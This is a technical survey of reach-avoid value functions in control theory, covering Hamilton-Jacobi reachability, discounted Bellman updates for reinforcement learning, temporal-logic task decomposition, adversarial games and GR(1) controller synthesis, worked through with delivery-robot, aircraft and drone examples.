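The value V(s) is the largest payoff that the controller can guarantee from s, and it measures the room for error. If the margins are distances in metres, V(s) = 0.5 means that the car can get half a metre inside the parking area while staying at least half a metre from every obstacle.

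### Continuous time and an opponent

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes value functions for systems that change continuously. In the version by Margellos and Lygeros, the state x changes at the rate f(x, u, d), where the controller picks u and the environment picks a disturbance d, such as wind. In the simplest case the system has to be in the target at a fixed final time T:

V(x, t) = max over strategies, min over disturbances, of min{ r(x(T)), smallest q(x(τ)) for τ from t to T }.

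The controller's strategy may react to the disturbance up to the present moment but not to its future. Margellos and Lygeros prove that V is the unique solution of

min{ q(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + min over d, max over u, of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

with V(x, T) = min{r(x), q(x)} at the final time. The second term inside the outer minimum is the rate at which V changes when both sides play their best moves. The equation therefore allows two cases. Either V stays constant under best play, or V equals the hazard margin q because the system is now at its tightest point. V can have kinks where these derivatives do not exist, so "solution" here means a viscosity solution, a weaker notion that still singles out one function.

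To allow arrival at any time up to T, Margellos and Lygeros give the controller an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the whole system. The controller can set it to zero on arrival, which freezes the state inside the target until T. This is only a mathematical device, and a real aircraft would keep flying after it reached the target. They apply the method to two aircraft that must each pass through a given region within a given time interval, in wind and without coming into conflict.

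The usual numerical method solves the equation on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. Finer grids also require shorter time steps. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, for a simple car with five state variables. They put the practical limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware, and a game between two cars, each with a position and a heading, already has six.

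### The one-step equation

For a system that moves in steps, V satisfies an equation that links each state to the next. Suppose for now that the controller acts alone. It can count its arrival now, which scores min{r(s), q(s)}, or later, which scores the smaller of q(s) and the value of the next state. It takes the better option:

V(s) = max{ min{r(s), q(s)}, min{q(s), max over u of V(next)} }.

Since q(s) appears in both options, this simplifies to

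V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over u of V(next) } }.

If there is a disturbance, "max over u" becomes "max over u, min over d". The formula is a numerical version of the set equation for the reach-avoid set. The inner maximum adds the target to the states from which the controller can force the system into the set, and the outer minimum removes the hazard. In the delivery robot example, if r is 1 at G and −1 elsewhere, and q is −1 at P and 1 elsewhere, then applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from min{r, q}, reproduces the backward search round by round.

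Like the set equation, this one has several solutions. The robot can stay at the dock D, so V(D) = 1 satisfies the equation even if the robot never reaches the target. The true value function is the smallest solution, and iteration from min{r, q} approaches it from below. A learning program usually starts from arbitrary guesses, so it could converge to a solution that counts waiting at the dock as success.

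A contraction would not have this problem. An update rule is a contraction if applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a fixed factor. Such a rule has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting guess.

A chain of three states shows that the reach-avoid equation does not give a contraction. State s₀ leads to s₁, s₁ leads to s₂, and s₂ leads to itself.

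| State | r | q | True value | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.115 | −0.24 |
| s₁ | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At s₂ the payoff is min{1, 2} = 1. At s₁ the hazard margin limits the value to 0.5, and the same limit applies at s₀. But the equation at s₂ is V = min{2, max{1, V}}, which any number from 1 to 2 solves. Repeating the update leaves guesses of 1 and 2 unchanged, so the gap between them never shrinks.

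### Discounting

Hsu and colleagues get a contraction by introducing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = γ · min{ max{ max over u of V(next), r(s) }, q(s) } + (1 − γ) · min{ r(s), q(s) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it stops, and the current state gets the score for arriving now. Taking minima and maxima never widens the gap between two estimates of the value function, and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

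In the chain with γ = 0.9, the equation for s₂ now has the single solution 1. The value of s₁ is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35, and that of s₀ is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.115. Both are correctly positive. With γ = 0.8, the value of s₁ is 0.2, but that of s₀ is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.24. The discounted value function therefore wrongly excludes s₀, although the system reaches the target from there in two steps with no choices to make. The same error occurs for any γ below about 0.87.

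Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set always lies inside the true reach-avoid set, so any error comes from leaving states out. They also prove that raising γ never removes a state from the discounted set. Under mild conditions, the discounted sets approach the true one as γ approaches 1. The discounted update averages the ordinary update with the score for arriving now. Arriving now is one of the controller's options, so its score is never higher than the ordinary update, and including it in the average cannot raise the value.

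Discounting also removes the self-justifying value at the dock. If the door can stay shut forever, V(D) is now −1, the correct value. A state in layer n of the backward search gets the value 2γⁿ − 1, and the dock is in layer k + 2 if the door never stays shut for more than k steps. For k = 1, the dock counts as a success only if γ is at least 0.794. For k = 98, the dock is 100 steps from the goal, and γ has to be at least 0.993. With a lower γ, a controller that relied on the sign of V would reject a delivery that it could guarantee.

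The threshold also depends on the scale of the margins. If r were −0.01 instead of −1 away from the goal, γ = 0.96 would be enough for the 100-step trip, even though the target and hazard would be the same.

### From tables to neural networks

The discounted equation lets a program learn the value function from experience, without knowing f. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the value of taking action u in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, the program shifts Q(s, u) partway towards the right-hand side of the equation, computed from its current estimates for the next state. Hsu and colleagues prove that a table of these estimates converges to the exact discounted values with probability 1 if the program keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

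A table, like a grid, grows exponentially with the system's dimension, so for larger systems they replaced it with a neural network, which the convergence proof does not cover. Raising γ toward 1 makes the solution more accurate but training harder. When they started with γ as high as 0.99, learning was extremely slow and the network learned the values poorly, so in the harder problems they raised γ in stages.

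Hsu and colleagues first compared their objective with the usual one, a discounted sum of costs, on the particle that cannot stop moving upwards. The sum-based learner got a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for colliding. It did reasonably well only if the penalty was the right size, and even then its paths often came close to the obstacles. In another layout, with two thin obstacles, it failed to steer around them when it started below them, whereas the reach-avoid learner got nearly all starting points right.

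They then tested the network's predictions by running the learned policy from many starting states and comparing each outcome with the sign of the network's value. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails.

| System | State dimensions | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
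| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defense game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The cars are Dubins cars, which move at constant speed and can only go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. Each must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must reach a region above the ground without crashing or leaving the screen. In the game, one Dubins car tries to reach a target before another car catches it.

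The theorem guarantees that the controller can succeed from every state in the discounted set, but this applies to the exact solution, which the network only approximates. A false success does not prove that the state lies outside the true reach-avoid set, since a better policy might succeed from there, but it does show that the prediction is unreliable for the current policy.

Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network's output as untrusted. Before accepting a state, the program simulates the learned policy from that state and checks whether the policy reaches the target safely. If the simulator is exact, the false-success rate is zero, because the program accepts a state only after the policy has succeeded from it in simulation. For the two cars, false failures remained at 4.8% and 2.5%, because the learned policy sometimes fails where the best possible policy would succeed. A shield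 can use the same check by allowing an action only if the learned policy would still succeed afterwards, but this alone does not stop the supervised policy from delaying its arrival forever.

Simulation gives a weaker result when there is an opponent, because it covers only the opponent's moves in that run. In the attack-defense game, Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting states from which the learned attacker had beaten the learned defender. They split 50 time steps into ten intervals and tried all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 defender plans that kept one action per interval. Where the best plan had not settled the game, they searched for another 50 steps. In 33% of the states, some plan stopped the attacker. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker straight away, while the successful plan blocked the way to the target. Guaranteeing success from a state requires showing that no disturbance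 can prevent it, and a learned opponent may miss the most damaging one.

Learned value functions have become more accurate since then, but they still need a separate check. Wang and colleagues write that learned certificates "carry no guarantee" because of approximation errors. They tested a five-dimensional car that only has to stay on a track. Two versions of the reinforcement learning approach wrongly labelled states as safe at rates of 1.45% and 0.22%, compared with 0.00% for a network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. These figures cover safety alone, and the researchers could measure them only because they had a grid solution for comparison.

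For a seven-dimensional racing car, where no such solution was available, they used a statistical check. They simulated a million random starting states for two seconds each and concluded, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that at most 1% of the certified set is unsafe. The check doesn't identify the unsafe states, and it covers only those two seconds. Other checks cover the worst case, but they need a known model or extra assumptions about the learned function.

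### Discounting without shrinking the set

Another way of discounting avoids the error at s₀. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each margin by γ raised to the number of steps taken so far. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a successful trace still gets a positive payoff. The equation becomes

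V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), γ · max over u, min over d, of V(next) } }.

This is a contraction too, and Li, Lee and colleagues prove that the states with V > 0 are exactly the reach-avoid set, whatever the discount factor. In the chain, s₀ gets 0.45 with γ = 0.9 and 0.4 with γ = 0.8. Both values are positive, so s₀ is in the set either way. The game has no deadline. The disturbance may respond to the controller's current move, so the guarantee is at least as strong as under Margellos and Lygeros's order of play.

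The inequality has to be strict. The target is the set of states where r > 0, and the permitted region is the set where q > 0. If a robot can stay safe forever but can never reach the target, its target margin is negative at every step, and discounting shrinks that margin towards zero, so its value is exactly 0. In the robot example, the trap T has value 0 and the pit P has value −1. Counting zero as success, as in the undiscounted version, would therefore count the trapped robot as successful.

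The set is now exact, but states far from the goal are hard to distinguish from states that never reach it. With γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps from the goal has the value γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, while a state from which the robot never arrives has the value 0. A neural network's error can easily be larger than that difference. With γ = 0.999, the value at 100 steps is about 0.9, so a discount factor close to 1 is still needed when the goal is many steps away.

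The size of a discounted value also bounds the arrival time. If r is never more than 1, a value of 0.45 with γ = 0.9 means that the controller can arrive within seven steps, because 0.9⁸ is below 0.45. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, use this property to derive guaranteed arrival times. Ordinary grid solvers may compute a set that is too large. Tabbara and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the value across each grid cell, accounting for everywhere the system could land from that cell. If the lower bound is positive, the controller can succeed from everywhere in the cell, within a time that the bound determines.

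If the controller has finitely many actions, Tabbara and colleagues' method also gives an upper bound, which can prove that success is impossible. The algorithm splits the cells where neither bound settles the outcome, and the bounds hold even if it stops early. The method assumes a known model without disturbances, and it still uses a grid, so they tested it on systems with at most five dimensions.

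In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) prove the corresponding continuous-time result for games with a worst-case disturbance. They weight the margins by an exponentially shrinking factor, and the resulting value function identifies the reach-avoid set exactly for any positive discount rate. Its update is a contraction, so the computation can start from any guess, whereas the earlier method with a fixed final time needs the right starting values. They also treat a stricter task in which the system must settle inside the target after arriving and obey the constraints forever.

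El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, connect this kind of discounting to reinforcement learning. They start from a discounted value function whose zero level, the boundary between success and failure, is the same as without discounting. They derive a one-step update that is a contraction and prove that its only solution matches the Hamilton-Jacobi solution, so a reinforcement learning program that uses this update approximates the right function. The result covers reaching a target or avoiding a hazard, but not both at once, and it assumes no disturbance. The results by Li, Lee and colleagues and by Li, Gong and Herbert go further on the combined problem.

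### Reaching the target at the lowest cost

A reach-avoid value function ranks outcomes by their margins and does not account for the resources used along the way. A drone with a limited battery may have many safe routes to its destination, and the designer wants the one that uses the least energy. The usual approach is to add up a reward for arriving and penalties for collisions and energy use, but the resulting policy then depends on how these terms are weighted. If the energy penalty is too large, the optimal policy saves energy by never reaching the destination.

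*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) adds two variables to the state: a flag that records whether the system has ever touched the hazard, and a budget z from which each step subtracts its cost. The system reaches the new target when it is in the old target, the flag shows no violation and the budget is not negative. Reaching the new target from an initial budget z₀ is equivalent to completing the original task at a cost of at most z₀. The lowest-cost successful policy is therefore the one that reaches the new target from the smallest z₀.

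The RC-PPO algorithm trains a single policy that takes the budget as an input. It then repeatedly halves the range of candidate budgets to search for the smallest one at which the learned value function still predicts success. On a pendulum that has to swing upright, the policy saves energy but never reaches the upright position if the budget is too small, and reaches it quickly but uses a lot of energy if the budget is large. At the selected budget, the policy swings the pendulum back and forth to build momentum, which takes longer but uses much less energy.

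In simulated tasks that also included walking robots and a drone in wind, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives, at up to 57% lower cost. When So and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for the conventional approach, none matched RC-PPO. They also prove that no choice of weights gives the optimal policy in one small example.

The equivalence assumes that each action has a single known outcome, so it does not carry over directly to random dynamics. RC-PPO also relies on a learned value function, trained with the discounting of Hsu and colleagues, so its choice of budget has no guarantee. When success is impossible, including the hazard in the target can also give two policies the same value even if only one of them hits the hazard, so the controller has no basis for preferring the safe failure.

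## Building longer tasks from reach-avoid pieces

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the system reaches its target. An aircraft that touches down on a runway without hitting anything has completed its reach-avoid task, even if it is going too fast to stop before the runway ends. Three stronger requirements also cover what happens afterwards.

| Requirement | Formula | Obligation after arrival |
|---|---|---|
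| Reach-avoid | ¬*hazard* U *target* | none |
| Reach-always-avoid | F *target* ∧ G ¬*hazard* | never touch the hazard |
| Reach-avoid-stay | FG *target* ∧ G ¬*hazard* | never touch the hazard, and from some point on never leave the target |
| Stabilize-avoid | G ¬*hazard* ∧ FG (*distance* < ε), for every ε > 0 | never touch the hazard, and settle ever closer to a chosen point or region inside the target |

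If the door never stays shut for more than one step, the delivery robot can satisfy reach-always-avoid by going from the dock to the goal G, then returning to the dock and waiting there forever. It cannot satisfy reach-avoid-stay or stabilize-avoid at G, because the only move from G is back to D.

### Solving for safety first

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove that two familiar computations solve reach-always-avoid for a controller that acts alone:

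1. Ignore the target and compute the safe value A(s), which is the largest hazard margin that the controller can maintain forever from s.
2. Replace the target margin r(s) with min{ r(s), A(s) } and solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem.

The new target contains only the target states from which the controller can stay safe forever. A controller that reaches one of these states safely can then switch to the safe strategy and complete the task. Any run that completes the task must pass through one of these states, so restricting the target rules out no solutions.

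Suppose the aircraft cannot fly slower than 60 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and cannot take off again after landing. It needs 60² / (2 × 3) = 600 metres to stop, but the runway is 500 metres long, and the hazard is the ground beyond its end. An aircraft circling overhead is in the safe set, if we ignore fuel, because it can keep circling. It is also in the reach-avoid set, because it can touch down without first entering the hazard. The landing would therefore be allowed if we only required the aircraft to be in both sets.

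The two-stage method rejects it. With margins in metres, the safe value at touchdown is at most 500 − 600 = −100, so the new target margin is also at most −100, and the circling aircraft gets a negative value. On a 700-metre runway, the safe value at the near end is +100, and the method accepts the landing.

A drug treatment can fail in the same way. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, simulate a patient whose total exposure to a drug in the blood has to reach a therapeutic threshold while the concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic limit. The reach-avoid controller reaches the threshold by quickly raising the concentration in the blood. The drug then moves into the kidneys and exceeds the toxic limit, even if treatment stops as soon as exposure reaches the threshold. The reach-always-avoid controller meets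 both requirements.

Reach-avoid-stay needs a different first stage, which computes the value of staying in the target and avoiding the hazard forever. That value then replaces r entirely.

The controller may have to keep track of whether it has already reached the target, because passing close to a hazard may be worthwhile on the way there but has no benefit afterwards. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state, the best target margin and the worst hazard margin so far, and prove that storing any more of the history cannot improve the result.

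### Two goals in either order

A robot that has to visit two goals can fail even if it could reach either one from its starting point, because reaching one may make the other unreachable. In one of the tasks that Sharpless and colleagues use, a simulated hopping robot must not dive into its first target, because it could not then reach the second.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the margins for the two goals, and let R₁ and R₂ be the value functions for reaching each goal alone. The combined task is equivalent to reaching a single new target, with the margin

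max{ min{ r₁, R₂ }, min{ r₂, R₁ } }.

To visit two goals in either order, the controller first aims for a new target, made up of the states in one goal from which it can still reach the other. The computation solves three reach problems, one for each goal and one for the new target.

For larger systems, Sharpless and colleagues use an algorithm called DOHJ-PPO, which trains neural networks for the component values and the combined value at the same time. In one experiment, they added random noise to the velocities of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and counted how many of 256 runs met both objectives. They compared the algorithm with the three strongest of their ten baselines. On reach-always-avoid, its peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the runner-up's except at the highest noise level, where every method did equally badly. With two goals, it led by over 30% in every setting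 but one, where it led by over 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The theorems do not cover random dynamics, because averaging over outcomes does not commute with taking maxima and minima, so the decomposition is only an approximation in this experiment.

### Turning a formula into a graph of values

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, extend the approach to a broad class of temporal-logic formulas. They score a trace on "φ or ψ" by the larger of its scores on φ and ψ, and on "φ and ψ" by the smaller. The value function is the maximum score over all action sequences. The value of "φ or ψ" is therefore the larger of the separate values of φ and ψ. The value of "φ and ψ" can be lower than the smaller of the separate values, since the best actions for φ may differ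 from the best actions for ψ.

The method therefore rewrites the formula until at least one side of each troublesome "and" is a condition on the current state, whose score does not depend on later actions. For two goals *a* and *b*, the rewriting is

F *a* ∧ F *b* ≡ F ( (*a* ∧ F *b*) ∨ (*b* ∧ F *a*) ).

Replacing the inner F *a* and F *b* with their value functions gives the two-goal rule above. Repeating this for a longer formula produces a graph in which each node is a reach-avoid or safety problem, with edges to the problems whose values it uses in its target. The task "visit *a* and *b*, and never hit the wall" needs four nodes: one for avoiding the wall forever, one for each goal alone, and one for both goals together. A program solves the wall node first, then the single-goal nodes, and then the combined task.

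The graph grows quickly if the goals can be visited in any order. N goals then need 2ᴺ − 1 reach-avoid values, one for each non-empty set of goals still to visit, so ten goals need 1,023. If the order is fixed, N values are enough.

A recurring goal puts a loop in the graph, because a visit to G is useful only if the robot can make another successful trip from the next state. The value function then appears in the definition of its own target, so no node in the loop can be solved first. Sharpless and colleagues give a discounted update for such loops, which is a contraction and whose solution approaches the correct value as the discount factor approaches 1.

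Their learning algorithm, VDPPO, uses one network for all the values in the graph and another for all the policies. In one test, a simulated point mass with controllable acceleration had to visit N targets in a fixed order without hitting buildings. The four baselines were a method that tracks progress through the formula with an automaton, a planner that samples possible trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with and without memory. Sharpless and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting conditions. VDPPO did best throughout and reliably completed sequences of up to 128 targets. They suggest that the baselines do poorly because the chance of completing a sequence by accident and learning from it shrinks exponentially with the sequence's length. When the targets could be visited in any order, every method got worse as N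 grew, though VDPPO still did best.

Even when the values are exact, a policy that always picks the action with the highest value can put off the goal forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) therefore constructs policies with memory, and it also uses the values as safety filters.

### Where an opponent breaks the decomposition

These rules assume that the controller acts alone. Against an opponent, even the rule for "or" can fail. Suppose the environment decides at a fork whether a robot takes a road past *a* and then *b*, or one past *b* and then *a*. The robot cannot guarantee either order in particular, but it always visits both. Computing the value of each order and taking the larger, which works without an opponent, would give the wrong result that the robot cannot guarantee visiting both.

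The two-goal rule still works at the fork because it does not fix the order of the goals in advance. When the robot reaches one goal, the rule requires only that it can still reach the other. In the drug-dosing paper, Hirsch and colleagues prove that this rule and the two-stage method for reach-always-avoid remain exact against an opponent, in continuous time and with a final deadline.

For longer tasks there is an extra condition. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider tasks in which the system has to reach a target under some constraint and then carry out a second task. They prove that the decomposition is exact if "obey the constraint until time *s*, then do the second task" never gets easier as *s* gets later. This gives a simple test for two common cases:

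- If the targets have a fixed order, the constraints must not grow stricter after a target is behind the system.
- If the order is free, the same constraint must apply throughout.

A small graph, simplified from their counterexample, shows why the condition matters. The robot starts at *a*, which is the first target. The environment then sends it along one of two routes to the second target, *b*:

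- *a*, *c*, *a′*, *b*, where *a′* also counts as the first target
- *a*, *d*, *b*

The robot may visit *c* before it reaches the first target, but must not visit *c* between the first target and the second.

Both routes satisfy the task. On the route through *c*, the visit to *a′* can count as reaching the first target, and *c* comes before that visit. On the route through *d*, the visit to *a* counts. But the decomposition must determine whether a visit counts when it happens. At *a*, the environment could still choose *c*, so the decomposition does not count the visit to *a*. If the environment then chooses *d*, the robot never gets to *a′*, so the decomposition reports that the robot cannot guarantee the task.

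If the rules banned *c* from the start, the environment could make the robot fail by sending it there, and the decomposition would be right.

In both examples, the decomposition may reject a possible task but never approves an impossible one. It approves a task only if the robot can guarantee reaching the first target in a state from which it can guarantee the rest, and that is enough to complete the whole task.

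### Reaching a target or lasting until a deadline

One way to handle "or" against an opponent is to solve both alternatives together. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this with the generalized reach-avoid task. The system must either reach a target, which may be moving, by the deadline T, or be in a given terminal set at T. It must also obey a constraint until it succeeds. If ℓ is the margin for the terminal set, the payoff is

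max{ max over s ≤ T of min{ r at s, smallest q up to s }, min{ ℓ at T, smallest q up to T } }.

Five older tasks are special cases of this one. In the table, setting r to −∞ removes the moving target, and setting q to +∞ removes the constraint.

| Older task | Settings |
|---|---|
| Be in the terminal set at T | r = −∞, q = +∞ |
| Reach the target by T | q = +∞, and ℓ ≤ r at T |
| Obey the constraint until T | r = −∞, and ℓ ≥ q at T |
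| Be in the terminal set at T and obey the constraint until then | r = −∞ |
| Reach-avoid by T | ℓ ≤ r at T |

If ℓ ≤ r at T, the terminal set adds nothing, because any system in it at T is also in the target. If ℓ ≥ q at T, any system that obeys the constraint at T is also in the terminal set.

Solving the alternatives separately is not enough, because a controller may be able to guarantee that at least one of them holds without being able to guarantee either one in particular. Suppose a point starts at −2 on a line and moves at speed u + d, where the controller picks u between 0 and 1 and the opponent picks d between −1 and 1. The point must either enter the interval between −1 and 1 within four seconds or be below 1 when the four seconds end. The controller cannot guarantee the first alternative, because the opponent can stop the point from moving right by playing d = −1. Nor can it guarantee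 the second, since playing d = 1 throughout pushes the point to 2 or beyond. But a point that finishes at 1 or above must have crossed the interval, so every run satisfies at least one alternative.

Hirsch and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a simulated drone over water, in gusts that last up to 10 seconds and can overpower it. The drone must stay within 9 metres of an antenna for the 10 seconds, or reach a landing pad before leaving that range. The baseline computes a value for each alternative and takes the larger. From one starting point they show, the drone cannot guarantee either alternative alone, but the controller for the combined task succeeds.

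The computation uses the same Hamilton-Jacobi equation as ordinary reach-avoid and changes only the condition at the final time, to V = min{ q, max{ r, ℓ } }. With this condition, a later task can also be attached by using its value function as ℓ. In a warehouse example, either robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or robot B must reach it within 40. The program first computes the value of A's task at second 40, when A has 20 seconds left. It then uses that value as ℓ to solve the first 40 seconds, when either robot may arrive. In the run Hirsch and colleagues show, B is too far away to arrive in time and is blocking A's path, so B moves aside.

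The method still becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. It also needs a finite deadline, so it cannot express a requirement to keep making deliveries forever.

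## GR(1) synthesis of controllers with recurring goals

A robot that has to make deliveries forever usually needs its environment to cooperate again and again, for example by opening a door. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of temporal logic for specifying tasks of this kind. An algorithm can find a controller for a GR(1) specification, or prove that none exists, much faster than for temporal logic in general. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) sets out the standard algorithm.

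### The form of a specification

A GR(1) specification has three parts for the environment and three for the controller. For the delivery robot, they are:

| Part | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | none | the robot starts at the dock |
| Safety rules | the shortcut leads only to the goal or the pit | obey the table of moves, and never enter the pit |
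| Recurring conditions | the door is open | the robot is at the goal |

An initial condition describes the first state. A safety rule relates the current state to the next one, and the environment's rules may restrict only its own next choice. A recurring condition describes a single state and has to hold infinitely often. With m recurring assumptions a₁, …, aₘ and n recurring goals g₁, …, gₙ, the last row of the table becomes

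(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ),

where the arrow means "implies". For the robot, this is GF *open* → GF *goal*.

If even one recurring assumption fails, the implication is true whether or not the controller meets any of its recurring goals. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door closes permanently, the robot is allowed to stop visiting rooms altogether, even those it can still reach.

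Many requirements fit the GR(1) form after some rewriting. For example, the designer can turn "every order is eventually followed by a delivery" into a recurring condition by adding a bit that an order switches on and a delivery switches off, and requiring the bit to be off infinitely often. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states.

### The strict reading

Reading the whole specification as a plain implication requires the controller to meet all its guarantees only if the environment meets all its assumptions. The controller could therefore break its own safety rules whenever it can make a recurring assumption fail afterwards.

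Suppose that a robot in the pit jams the door shut permanently. A robot that always takes the shortcut then satisfies the plain implication, because each trip ends either in a delivery or in the pit. If it ends in the pit, the door is not open infinitely often, so the controller has no further obligations.

GR(1) synthesis therefore uses a stricter reading. If the environment's initial condition holds, the controller has three obligations:

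1. Its own initial condition must hold.
2. At every step, if the environment has obeyed its safety rules so far, the controller must obey its own.
3. If the environment obeys its safety rules forever and every recurring assumption holds infinitely often, every recurring goal must hold infinitely often too.

Let θₑ and θₛ be the initial conditions of the environment and the controller, and let ρₑ and ρₛ be their safety rules. If H means "at every step so far", the strict reading is

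Under the strict semantics of GR(1), the controller must satisfy (θₑ → θₛ) ∧ (θₑ → G((H ρₑ) → ρₛ)) ∧ ((θₑ ∧ G ρₑ) → (GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ → GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)). Here θₑ and θₛ are the initial conditions of the environment and the controller, and ρₑ and ρₛ are the constraints on their moves. G means "always", H means "at every step so far", and GF means "infinitely often". If the environment satisfies θₑ, the controller must satisfy θₛ and must obey ρₛ at every step up to which the environment has obeyed ρₑ. If the environment also obeys ρₑ forever and every assumption aᵢ holds infinitely often, the controller must reach every goal gⱼ infinitely often.

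The second obligation rules out the shortcut. When the robot falls into the pit, the environment has not broken any of its safety rules, so the controller has violated the specification whatever the door does later.

Any controller that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the plain one, but the converse is false. Bloem and colleagues describe a game in which the environment and the controller must each increase their own number at every step. The environment's number cannot exceed 10 and the controller's cannot exceed 5, so both must eventually fail. The specification is realizable under the plain reading because the environment is certain to fail eventually, but it is unrealizable under the strict reading because the controller fails first. If the limits are swapped, it is realizable under both.

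The strict reading still permits a controller to make an assumption fail by legal moves, such as by parking where it blocks the door.

### Three nested loops

The algorithm treats the specification as a game. At each step the environment sets its variables, and the controller sees them before it moves. A player with no legal move loses. The controllable predecessor Cpre(X) therefore contains the states from which the controller can answer every legal environment move with a legal move into X. Cpre enforces the safety rules, so the loops only have to handle the recurring conditions.

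The winning region is

W = νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (gⱼ ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Cpre(Y) ∪ (¬aᵢ ∩ Cpre(X)) ].

As before, ν marks a loop that removes states and μ marks one that adds them. The three sets correspond to three kinds of move:

- **Z, the outer loop:** the controller has reached the current goal gⱼ and moves to a state from which it can meet every goal again.
- **Y, the middle loop:** the controller moves closer to the current goal.
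- **X, the inner loop:** the controller waits while the assumption aᵢ does not hold.

Cycling does not count as progress in the middle loop, just as in the reach-avoid search. The inner loop allows cycles in which the assumption fails forever. A robot may wait in such a cycle indefinitely because the specification then no longer requires a delivery.

If there are several assumptions, the inner loop runs separately for each one. Suppose there are two doors, each assumed to open infinitely often, and the robot may wait whenever at least one is shut. If the doors open alternately, both assumptions hold, but the robot can wait forever. The algorithm prevents this by requiring each waiting phase to rely on a single assumption.

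### The delivery robot

To run the algorithm on the delivery robot, let a state consist of the robot's position and one bit for the door's current setting. Crossing from J leads to G if the door is open in the current state, and leaves the robot at J if it is shut. There is one assumption and one goal. Z starts as the set of all states, and the middle loop adds states to Y as follows:

1. G joins with either door setting, because it is the goal and its only move leads to D, which is in Z. No other state can join by waiting. At J with the door shut, for instance, the door may open at the next step, and J with the door open is not yet in the set.
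2. J with the door open joins, because crossing leads to G. The robot can now wait at J, so J with the door shut joins too. D with the door shut joins because the robot can move to J, which is in the set with either door setting.
3. D with the door open joins, because the robot can move to J.
4. Nothing joins, so the middle loop stops.

The shortcut S never joins the set, because the environment can choose the pit. The trap T doesn't join either, because a robot there can wait while the door is shut but has no move that brings it closer to G when the door opens.

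The outer loop repeats the calculation with Z reduced to D, J and G, each with both door settings. G leads to D, which is still in Z, so the result is the same and the algorithm stops with the winning region {D, J, G}. The trap was in the safe set, but it is not in the winning region because a trapped robot can never deliver again.

Without the assumption about the door, the controller has no waiting moves, so the middle loop finds only G and J with the door open. On the next pass G drops out, because D is no longer in Z, and J drops out with it. The winning region is empty, as it was when the door was treated as purely adversarial.

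The result also depends on how the model treats the door. If crossing required the door to stay open for two steps in a row, the environment could open it for only one step at a time. The door would be open infinitely often, but the robot would never get through. For the vacuum robot, Krishna and colleagues describe a hostile environment that opens a door while the robot is far away and closes it when the robot tries to pass.

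### Reading off the strategy

The program saves the sets that the middle and inner loops compute, and the strategy comes directly from them.

| State | Round in which it joined | Move | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | go to D | goal reached, start again |
| J, door open | 2 | cross to G | closer |
| J, door shut | 2 | keep trying to cross | wait |
| D, door shut | 2 | go to J | wait |
| D, door open | 3 | go to J | closer |

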